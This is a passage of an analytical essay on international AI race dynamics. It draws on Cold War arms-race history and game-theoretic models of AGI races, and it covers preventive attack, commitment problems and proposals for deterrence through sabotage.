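Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek published a survey experiment in 2024 that asked members of the public in two rival states, China and the United States, about each other's country. They found evidence consistent with the security dilemma, especially among the Chinese respondents. They also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed which policies people preferred, often towards escalation, and the effect depended on what they already believed. For example, an American who imagines how frightened China's leaders must be may conclude that they are about to arm.

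*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reuses data from surveys and experiments in the two countries, reports instead that taking the other side's perspective reduced support for escalation, while nationalism was consistently associated with hawkish views. The preprint has not yet been peer-reviewed, so the 2024 finding deserves more weight. Abbe (2026), writing for American policymakers, likewise treats perspective-taking as a risk as well as a remedy.

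Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results in which researchers had given the same treatment to political elites and to the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the gap between them. In three large group experiments, Kertzer and his co-authors also found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices. These results make it harder to dismiss the experiments just because the participants were students and survey respondents rather than presidents and generals. But the stakes were still small, with AU$30 to lose, and someone who would press the button for AU$1.50 might hesitate for weeks over a real missile, or might have no time to hesitate.

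### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is a better test than 1914 in one respect, because we know what its founders feared, that they were mistaken, and roughly when they found out.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. They told the British government that no shelter would protect people against such a bomb, and that the best answer to a German one would be the threat of using one in return. They therefore wanted work to begin at once, even if Britain never meant to use the bomb to attack. The physicists who pressed Washington to act also feared a German bomb. The United States spent about $2 billion on its bomb project, which employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

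The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. By the middle of 1942 German officials had decided that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept their own project small. Physicists on both sides knew about fission, but only the Allies thought a bomb could decide the war, and only they hurried to build one. Germany was also much poorer and under heavier pressure, so the difference in beliefs doesn't fully explain the difference in effort.

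In November 1944, American investigators found German scientific papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and no prospect of one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the bomb project when he learned this, but almost no one else did. Germany surrendered the following May, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later said that his staff never worked harder than in the period after the surrender.

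By then the project continued for other reasons. The United States was still at war with Japan. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from his first weeks in charge. The project's cost was another reason to finish it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, then a senior White House official, warned Roosevelt that spending so much without a result would cause political trouble. The belief about Germany therefore explains why the project began much better than it explains why it was finished.

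### The bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s, many Americans thought the Soviet Union was about to overtake them in the means of delivering nuclear weapons. The danger was a surprise attack that would destroy American bombers on the ground.

The alarm first concerned bombers. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, observers counted far more of a new long-range bomber than they had expected, reportedly because the same few aircraft circled and flew past again. In 1956, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 heavy bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200. Congress meanwhile gave the Air Force roughly $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, and Boeing had built 744 B-52 bombers by the time production ended in 1962. But the Air Force wanted B-52s anyway, and the first had entered service before the air show.

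The missile scare followed the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Estimates in 1958 allowed for 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In August 1960 the American services and the CIA still disagreed about how many there would be by mid-1961. The Air Force, which would own most of the American missiles built in reply, expected about 200. The CIA expected about 150, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, expected about 50. The Soviet Union seems to have had about four ready to launch. All the estimates were far too high, but the size of each service's error matched its interests closely enough to suggest that wanting the weapons shaped beliefs about the Soviet threat, as well as being shaped by them.

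*The Damocles Delusion* offers another reason why the stronger country was so frightened. It finds, from experiments and the published American diplomatic record of the Cold War, that people who feel more powerful tend to see more threat from others. In the diplomatic record, officials' sense of American strength helped to explain how threatening they found the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. If so, part of the fear came from feeling powerful, and better counts of Soviet missiles would not have removed it.

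The contrast between Eisenhower and his critics is the clearest sign that beliefs made a difference. Eisenhower had seen photographs from U-2 spy planes and doubted that the gaps were real. In 1957 an expert panel urged him to spend about $44 billion over several years, much of it on shelters, and he rejected most of it. Senators who believed in the missile gap, including John F. Kennedy, wanted a faster build-up. But Eisenhower also hated deficits, and Kennedy was running for president, so each man had another reason for his position.

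By 1967 the United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. The submarines were a sensible response to the fear of surprise attack, but that fear less easily explains the thousand Minuteman missiles on land. Some Air Force commanders had asked for several times as many, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly settled on a thousand because he thought Congress would not accept fewer.

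### After the correction

False beliefs seem to have had the most influence at the beginning of these programmes, when the rival was secretive and the people warning about it had no other strong reason to build. They then lasted two to four years. The German bomb had stopped being a serious prospect more than two years before the Allies could be sure. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union began in July 1956, and within about two years estimates of Soviet bomber numbers had fallen. Belief in the missile gap lasted from the end of 1957 until September 1961, when photographs from the first spy satellites brought the official estimate down to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers.

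Each mistake ended when a new way of observing became available, and argument over the old evidence had achieved much less. That fits another of the group experiments by Kertzer and his co-authors, in which groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed it less when new information arrived.

Correcting the belief did not end the race in any of these cases. The bomb project continued against other enemies, and fear of a missile gap began almost as soon as fear of a bomber gap ended. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the next month Kennedy asked for more missile submarines and twice the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The correction may have kept the American total below what the Air Force wanted, but it covered only the missiles the Soviet Union already had. McNamara explained in 1967 that he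 had been insuring against the number it might build later, and that with better information the United States would have needed a smaller force. By then the Soviet Union was building missiles on the scale that American analysts had wrongly predicted in 1958. Soviet leaders' reasons included their humiliation over Cuba in 1962 and, surely, the American lead. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles around 1970.

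## How a belief in a decisive lead makes developers hurry

Someone who thinks that the first country to reach AGI wins for good has a reason to hurry now, because they believe the loser would have no chance to catch up. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could answer the American missile lead of the early 1960s by building more missiles later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this reasoning as a game simple enough to work through by hand.

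Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep to a baseline pace or accelerate. Accelerating means giving less attention to reducing risk. One country is certain to reach AGI first, and it receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which covers whatever it gains from using AGI once the first has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from dangers such as losing control of the system or someone using it to make a weapon of mass destruction.

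A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first rather than second is worth *A* − *B*. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, accelerating is better whatever the other country does.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80, or 16. The table shows what a country can expect in each case.

| | Both hold back | Both accelerate | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone |
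|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 10 | 60 | 50 | 66 | 34 |
| *c* = 20 | 60 | 40 | 56 | 24 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 66 instead of 60 if the other holds back, and 50 instead of 34 if the other accelerates. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and get 50 when they could have had 60 by holding back. When *c* is 20, a country that expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too, since accelerating alone would bring only 56. But a country that expects the other to accelerate still prefers to accelerate, which brings 40 instead of 24. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are therefore both stable, and the two countries are back in Rousseau's stag hunt, where each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

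A developer may believe that the winner takes nearly everything and still see little point in hurrying, because hurrying would hardly change who wins. If *x* were 0.45, accelerating would gain only 0.05 × 80, or 4, and restraint would be stable even with *c* at 10. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

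### One believer is enough

Abraham, Kavner and Moon assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and leave differing perceptions to later work. The calculation that follows, which is not in their paper, uses their payoffs to work out what happens when the two sides disagree.

Let *c* be 10 again. The first country thinks that coming second is worth 20, so it accelerates whatever it expects its rival to do. The second country thinks that AGI will spread quickly and that coming second is worth 60, so accelerating gains it only 0.2 × 40, or 8. It would hold back if the first did, because mutual restraint is worth 80 to it and accelerating alone is worth 78. But once it expects the first to accelerate, holding back is worth 62 and joining in is worth 70, so it joins in. It loses the 10 either way, so *c* no longer gives it a reason to hold back, and both countries race even though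 only one of them believes in a decisive lead.

The second country will accelerate if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the first will. Accelerating gains it 8 whatever the first does, and adds the shared loss of 10 only if the first would have held back. If the shared loss were 100 instead of 10, the second country would accelerate only if it were more than 92% sure that the first would, so a large enough danger does lead a mildly suspicious country to hold back.

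Two countries may hurry even if neither believes that a lead would be decisive. If both think coming second is worth 60, but each suspects that the other thinks it is worth 20, each will expect the other to accelerate and will try to do so first. Each will then take the other's haste as proof that its suspicion was right.

This makes racing poor evidence that a government believes in a decisive lead. Once a rival is accelerating, a country has a reason to follow if *A* is even slightly larger than *B*, so a government that speeds up in response may think a lead is worth very little. Persuading that government that no lead will last achieves nothing, since it half believes that already. It would help to persuade the country that accelerated first, but only if the follower hears about the change of mind and trusts what it hears.

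The result depends on the assumption that the second country's haste adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two rushed programmes may be riskier than one. If the second country's acceleration raised the loss from 10 to 20, that country would get 60 by joining in and 62 by holding back, so the first country would race alone.

### Restraint over many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run in rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. This means that if a rival breaks an agreement, a country can punish it by accelerating from the next round onwards.

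Suppose *c* is 10, both countries have *B* at 20 and neither earns anything along the way. A country that breaks the agreement gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it arrives later. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, breaking the agreement yields 51.6 on average, less than the 60 from keeping it. So restraint can last even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Breaking the agreement is the better choice only if the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds is above 62.5%. Someone who expects the last stretch before AGI to take only weeks might well put it that high, and a country that cannot see what its rival is doing may not respond at all. This is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize ways to verify that the other side is keeping the agreement.

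The income a country earns before AGI arrives also affects whether accelerating is worthwhile. Suppose that, in a version of the game where each country fixes its pace at the start, *c* is 20 and accelerating alone leaves a country 4 worse off than mutual restraint. If AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, the country can expect nine rounds of income first, so an extra 0.45 a round from selling better products sooner would make acceleration worthwhile. If the chance is one in two, it can expect only one such round and would need more than 4 extra in that round. Ordinary revenue should therefore matter more to people who think AGI is far off, while beliefs about the final prize and danger should matter more to people who think it is close.

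### How much safety a leader gives up

A country in that game can choose between only two speeds. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman instead let each developer choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster. This description follows the restatement of the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021).

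Winning safely is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of losing depends on a parameter called enmity. A rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1 and as good as winning when it is 0. Someone who thinks that a hostile winner would dominate everyone else permanently has an enmity close to 1.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.8 and everyone knows both figures. If the leader chose perfect safety, the laggard could win by choosing a little less than 0.8, which would be worth nearly 0.8 to it, whereas losing would be worth 0.2. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.25, the level at which the laggard no longer gains by overtaking it. To catch up, the laggard would then have to cut its own safety to 0.05, and winning would be worth 0.05 to it, the same as losing (a fifth of 0.25). The leader wins with a 75% chance of disaster.

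In general, when these figures are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, reaching full safety once the lead is as large as the enmity. Halving enmity to 0.4 in the example would lower the chance of disaster to 50%. The leader wins the race in both cases, so its fear of being overtaken affects only the chance of disaster.

Bova and colleagues consider having developers promise in advance to give a large part of any enormous profits to good causes, which would make losing the race less bad. If the winner gives away half, and developers regard those gifts as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 has the effect of 0.5, and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise, and Bova and colleagues accept that it might have the power to disrupt the courts, so the people most worried about losing would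 have the least reason to trust the promise.

### Launching a system that will probably do harm

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers a later stage of the race, when two players could each launch an AGI and must decide whether to go first. Tan assumes that the player who goes second gets almost nothing from a system that works but suffers as much as the first from one that doesn't.

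Suppose a working system is worth 60, launching it costs 10, it has an even chance of working, and a failure would do 100 in harm to each player. A player that launches can expect half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10, or −30. If it waits, the rival launches an equally dangerous system, and the player can expect −50. So it launches, even though it expects a loss and both players would be better off if neither launched.

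Players still launch if the catastrophe is ten times worse. Launching is then worth −480 and waiting is worth −500, so launching is still better by 20. The expected harm from the catastrophe lowers the value of both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players launch at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 20 to 120 in the original example and from 20 to 1,020 with the worse catastrophe. In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from attacking can expect to survive, so the horror of a nuclear war is a reason not to start one.

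Tan also expects that a limited accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. If the accident convinced both players that a system had only a one-in-four chance of working, the smallest prize worth launching for would rise from 20 to 40, so they would still launch for a prize of 60.

This result assumes that the rival launches an equally unsafe system straight away. In Tan's own model, safety improves with research time, so a rival that felt less pressure might launch later and more safely. Once holding back makes the outcome any safer, the size of the catastrophe matters again. If waiting raised the rival's chance of success from 50% to 60%, waiting would be worth −40 with the smaller catastrophe, and the player would still launch. With the larger one, waiting would be worth −400 and launching −480, so the player would wait.

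A player may also think that its own system is safer than the rival's. If it gives its own system a 50% chance of being safe and the rival's 40%, the advantage of launching first grows from 20 to 30 with the smaller catastrophe, and to 120 with the larger. Tan calls this increase the "saviour premium". It gives the people who are most afraid of AI the strongest reason to hurry, even if they don't want to dominate anybody, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two rivals can easily both believe that their own system is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

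Tan considers it significant that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning of extinction. The model predicts this, but the same thing would happen if the people in charge didn't believe the warnings.

### When self-interest favours a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. In their model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins builds a safe system.

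The paper's formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states that see no value in coming second and face fairly little uncertainty about the technology. These states will race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, they may both pause or both race, depending on trust. Above 8.9, each state does better to pause even if its rival races. If coming second were worth 30% as much as winning, the two thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When states believe a lead will be decisive, a catastrophe therefore has to look worse before a pause makes sense.

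In this example, a state that pauses while its rival races cuts its chance of winning from 50% to about 18%. But if it does win, the world gets a safe system, so the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to a little over 12%. If a catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction justifies the lower chance of winning.

This explains the disagreement with Tan. In Tan's game, a player that waits leaves the danger unchanged, so the harm from a catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. The same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model once the rival has accelerated, although fear of the shared harm can still keep two countries from starting. Roussel and colleagues assume that a cautious state can reduce the danger on its own, because it might win. That assumption is generous for a moratorium. A state that stopped work entirely would have no chance of winning, so its pause would leave the risk at 15%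 and Tan's reasoning would apply.

Roussel and colleagues say they depart from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman by letting a catastrophe be worse than a victory is good. This seems to be mostly a change of units. A winner-takes-all race in which catastrophe is four times as bad as winning is good is the same as a race with an enmity of 0.2. The more important difference is in the choices each model allows. Armstrong's developers can give up a little safety and be certain of overtaking an equal rival, so with public information two equals undercut each other until no safety is left. Roussel's states can only pause completely or accept the full 15% risk, and racing improves their odds without guaranteeing victory. Governments probably do face some all-or-nothing choices like this, but a company deciding how long to test a model can shorten the testing by a week at a time.

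The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. Readers can check the mathematics for themselves, but the conclusion depends on how bad governments think a catastrophe would be, which is much harder to check.

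### Whether falling behind makes people reckless

These models also disagree about who is most likely to take risks. Roussel and colleagues find cases where a leader with a large enough lead pauses while the laggard races, because the leader will probably win anyway and the laggard has little to lose. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard uses a risky technology before catching up only if it is fairly close behind and the rivals are highly adversarial. It holds off if it is far behind or could accept losing. Between highly adversarial rivals, the shared risk can therefore fall when the laggard catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can backfire, because competitors who had avoided its riskiest versions may start to use them.

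Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, players chose between "safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "unsafe" development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. Depending on the group, the chance of a setback for someone who had always played unsafe was 10%, 60% or 90%.

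The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In an analysis after the experiment, they found that players responded to their opponents. When a player was level with their opponent and had just played safe, seeing the opponent play unsafe multiplied the player's odds of playing unsafe next by about 1.8 or 1.9.

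The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing unsafe, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step of lead. Players' choices also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, so these associations may not be causal.

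The response to opponents fits the one-believer result, since people followed a rival's haste whatever their own taste for risk. But the experiment doesn't test whether a belief in a decisive lead starts a race. The winner took the whole prize in every group, so there is no comparison with how people would have played if coming second had paid 60. The risk also fell on the winner alone, whereas the models are mainly about risks that everyone shares. Tan would expect a private penalty to restrain people much better than a shared one, but raising it from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

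In Intelligence Rising, a richer simulation, players take the parts of governments and AI companies. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 games held over four years. They reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world, and that players repeatedly made international agreements, but that it was then unclear how robust these were. This suggests that people under competitive pressure look for ways out of it. The account doesn't show why players raced, because it relies on the organisers' observations and doesn't compare players with different beliefs about winning.

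### What the models leave out

In most of these games, coming second is a poor result by assumption. Abraham and colleagues point out that a country that comes second might learn from the leader's work and avoid its mistakes. If *B* were as large as *A*, a country would gain nothing by accelerating, and if *B* were larger, each country would want the other to go first. Whether coming second would be this good for an AGI developer depends on how easily it could copy the first developer and whether the first would let it.

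A leader could also deliberately make second place more attractive. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the example with *A* at 100 and *c* at 10, raising *B* from 20 to 60 would be enough to make restraint stable. Similarly, in Tan's calculation with the smaller catastrophe, guaranteeing the second player about 45% of the prize would stop both players from launching before it was in their joint interest.

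Adding developers probably makes matters worse. Tan argues that the harm from a catastrophe would still cancel out between any two of them. In Armstrong's model, adding developers shrinks the average gap between the best two, which leaves the leader less room for safety. If enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 83% with two developers and 92% with five. The one-believer result also suggests that more developers make matters worse. If each developer has a one-in-five chance of believing in a decisive lead, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two developers and 89% with ten. But each developer has a smaller chance of winning when there are ten, however fast it goes, which weakens its reason to hurry.

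Abraham and colleagues treat a country as a single player that sets the pace for its companies. In practice, a company may be racing another company in the same city while its government is thinking about a rival across the Pacific. Roussel and colleagues add that a ruling party may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest, and AI can change a lot in four years.

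Rushing may not even help a company win, because it might cause a small accident that provokes a public backlash and delays the company, making a slower developer more likely to come first. The race may also continue after one developer wins. If the loser built an unsafe system a year later, a cautious winner would only have delayed the danger, unless it was able and willing to stop the loser.

The players in these games can speed up, slow down or launch, but they cannot hold a rival back. A real government that fears coming second could try to sabotage the leader's work instead of speeding up its own.

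## How the same belief could lead to sabotage or preventive attack

It is not obvious why a state losing the race to AGI would attack the leader's programme rather than negotiate. War destroys things that both sides want, so some agreement should leave both better off than fighting. Suppose two states disagree over something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

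In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when both would prefer an agreement. One of his answers was that states have reasons to exaggerate their strength and determination, so each may misjudge what the other will accept. Another was that a state may be unable to bind itself to an agreement. This commitment problem is especially bad when one side is getting stronger. The rising state would promise to share later if that kept the other from attacking now, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was strong enough to take everything. The other state can foresee this and may attack now.

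In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Governments keep promises partly because they will have to deal with each other again, and a country that dominated everyone would have less reason to worry about that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. An aggressive government could also make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it once it had the lead. Even a sincere promise might not last, because governments change and people may want more once they can get it.

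Having companies, rather than the government, build American AI may not reduce the risk of sabotage or preventive attack. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at the board game Go. The military researchers treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### When falling behind is worth a war

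In "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), Robert Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. In simplified notation, let *B* be the value of everything the two states have to divide, now and later. Let *D* be what the declining state can expect from fighting now, and *R* what the rising state can expect. Let *R′* be what the rising state could get by force once it is stronger, reduced a little because it comes later. Bargaining fails if

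*R′* − *R* > *B* − (*D* + *R*)

The two states fight when the rising state gains more from its growing strength (the left side) than a war now would waste (the right side).

Since *R* appears on both sides, the condition reduces to *D* > *B* − *R′*, which is the comparison from the declining state's point of view. The rising state will eventually insist on *R′*, so peace can give the declining state at most *B* − *R′*, even if it gets everything in the meantime. If it expects more than that from fighting now, no believable offer will stop it.

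In an invented example, a leader and a laggard in AI have 100 to divide, 10 of it before AGI arrives and 90 afterwards. If the laggard attacks now, each can expect half of the 100 minus 10 for the cost of the war. *D* and *R* are therefore both 40, and the war would waste 20. If the leader gains a decisive lead, it can take all of the 90 without a fight. If it doesn't, it can expect 35 from fighting over the 90, which is half of it minus 10. (The example ignores the reduction for delay.)

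If the laggard thinks there is a 20% chance of a decisive lead, *R′* is 46. The shift in power is only 6, and the leader can offer enough to keep the peace. If the laggard thinks the chance is 60%, *R′* is 68, the shift is 28, and the laggard attacks. It attacks whenever it thinks the chance is above about 45%, even though both sides would prefer a deal that gave the laggard 45 and the leader 55. Most of the laggard's 45 would have to come after AGI arrived, when the leader might no longer need to hand it over.

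Now suppose the leader has nuclear weapons, and the laggard thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the leader would use them in response to an attack. Nuclear retaliation would leave the laggard 250 worse off, so the expected value of attacking falls by 25, from 40 to 15, and the threshold rises to about 91%.

| Laggard's estimate of the chance of a decisive lead | Most that peace can give the laggard | If attacking is worth 40 | If the risk of nuclear retaliation lowers that to 15 |
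|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54 | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace |
| 60% | 32 | Attacks | Keeps the peace |
| 95% | 13 | Attacks | Attacks |

The rows differ only in what the laggard believes. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues more generally in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI will not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a government in the bottom row is mistaken, but it would still attack.

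The example also suggests that a promise of restraint can help even if the laggard partly doubts it, because the leader only has to lower the laggard's estimate from 60% to 45%. Patell and Guest similarly argue that restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use that lead against them. Rivals who expect to catch up need even less reassurance, because the promise only has to last until they do.

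### Who would attack, and when

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states could be tempted to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to rivals. Jack Clark (2025), who works at Anthropic, quotes the four variables from RAND's version of the study in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well the different ways of preventing it would work, what those would cost, and whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

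Most of this fits into Powell's condition. The expected shift is the left side, and the effectiveness and cost of an attack determine *D*. The belief that conflict is inevitable adds to the condition, because a stronger neighbour is a threat only if it is likely to use its strength. Canada has lived beside a much stronger United States for more than a century without launching a preventive war.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. According to the passages Clark quotes, the danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Leaders would need to hold many beliefs at once, including that force would work without starting a war that ruins them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through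 the economy and the armed forces, states have time to catch up and less reason to attack. Slow change is also safer under Powell's condition, because if power shifts in small steps, a declining state can ask for a concession at each step while it is still strong enough to insist.

Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The working paper uses the term "preventive war". RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, refers instead to "preventive attacks", while still describing the probability of war as low. The new term is broader because a government could bomb or sabotage a laboratory without the victim fighting back, so smaller attacks could be likely even if war is not.

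A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a laggard has to act on a forecast. This may help explain the finding about monopolies, even though a state about to lose everything has more to fear than one about to lose its advantage. The monopolist may also expect to defend itself well against retaliation, which makes attacking less risky.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this only limited support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to stay that way. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had little ability to hit back. The contrast fits the idea that states are much less likely to attack when they expect heavy losses.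 Even with the only atomic bombs, the United States would have faced such losses in a war with the Soviet Union in the 1940s because of the Soviet army in Europe.

Clark concludes that people who advise governments about AI face a dilemma. Leaving leaders ignorant of how powerful AI may become seems irresponsible, but leaders who are convinced of its power are more likely to consider an attack. This applies both to people who warn about AI in the hope of slowing it down and to those who want to win the race.

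### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the willingness to attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he took charge of AI at Meta. They propose mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, modeled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under this arrangement, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. Because each state expects this, none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the great powers are already more or less in this situation, and want to make it more stable.

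MAIM would avoid the commitment problem by stopping anyone from becoming strong enough to break its promises. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since written that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this overlooks that states could deliberately build trust.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* collects criticisms of MAIM from people at RAND, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and his own organisation, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), along with replies by Hendrycks and Khoja. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the state threatening sabotage, though the roles could be reversed. For the threat to work, China has to see what the Americans are doing, be able to stop it, and convince them that it will.

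Delaney expects China to monitor American AI closely, and doubts that American projects are secure enough to prevent it. But China could know exactly what a company was building and still misjudge the result. He notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also notice too late if AI went very suddenly from useful to overwhelmingly powerful. If progress were slow enough, China could keep up and would have no need to attack. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to respond.

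China would also have to decide when to act, which is hard because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. The most natural line is the point at which AI systems start to speed up AI research, but that happens by degrees, so the United States could keep adding a little more computing power without giving China an obvious moment to intervene. Vague threats can still work, though. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility makes it more careful. China could also start with minor sabotage, which would show the Americans where its limits were and leave time to negotiate.

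In assessing whether China could stop an American project, Delaney says that computing power is vulnerable because it is very concentrated at present. The United States could protect it better or spread it out, but that would take time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime. He counts the threat as carried out only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months, which is close to the six and a half months by which 80,000 Hours thinks the best Chinese models trail the American ones. If China kept working during a delay of that length, it could remove most of the American lead. The sabotage would then look like an attempt to win, and Delaney thinks that sabotaging and racing at the same time would probably provoke the Americans to escalate.

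Making the threat believable may be the hardest part. China would be attacking a nuclear power, and the United States could announce in advance that it would retaliate. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Governments now regard open attacks on a great power's civilian AI projects as far outside the norm, although norms can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but it did so during an existing conflict, not to stop anyone from gaining a lead in AI.

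Secret sabotage would be less likely to start a war. Mueller, who also assessed MAIM with two RAND colleagues in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), points out that secret sabotage is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy also has a drawback for the saboteur. If the Americans blame a failure on their own engineers, they will repair the damage and carry on without learning that China objects.

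### Why sabotage deters less than nuclear weapons

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM lacks the certainty of nuclear deterrence. A state that launches a nuclear attack can be almost sure of a devastating response, but one that seeks AI dominance may hope the sabotage fails.

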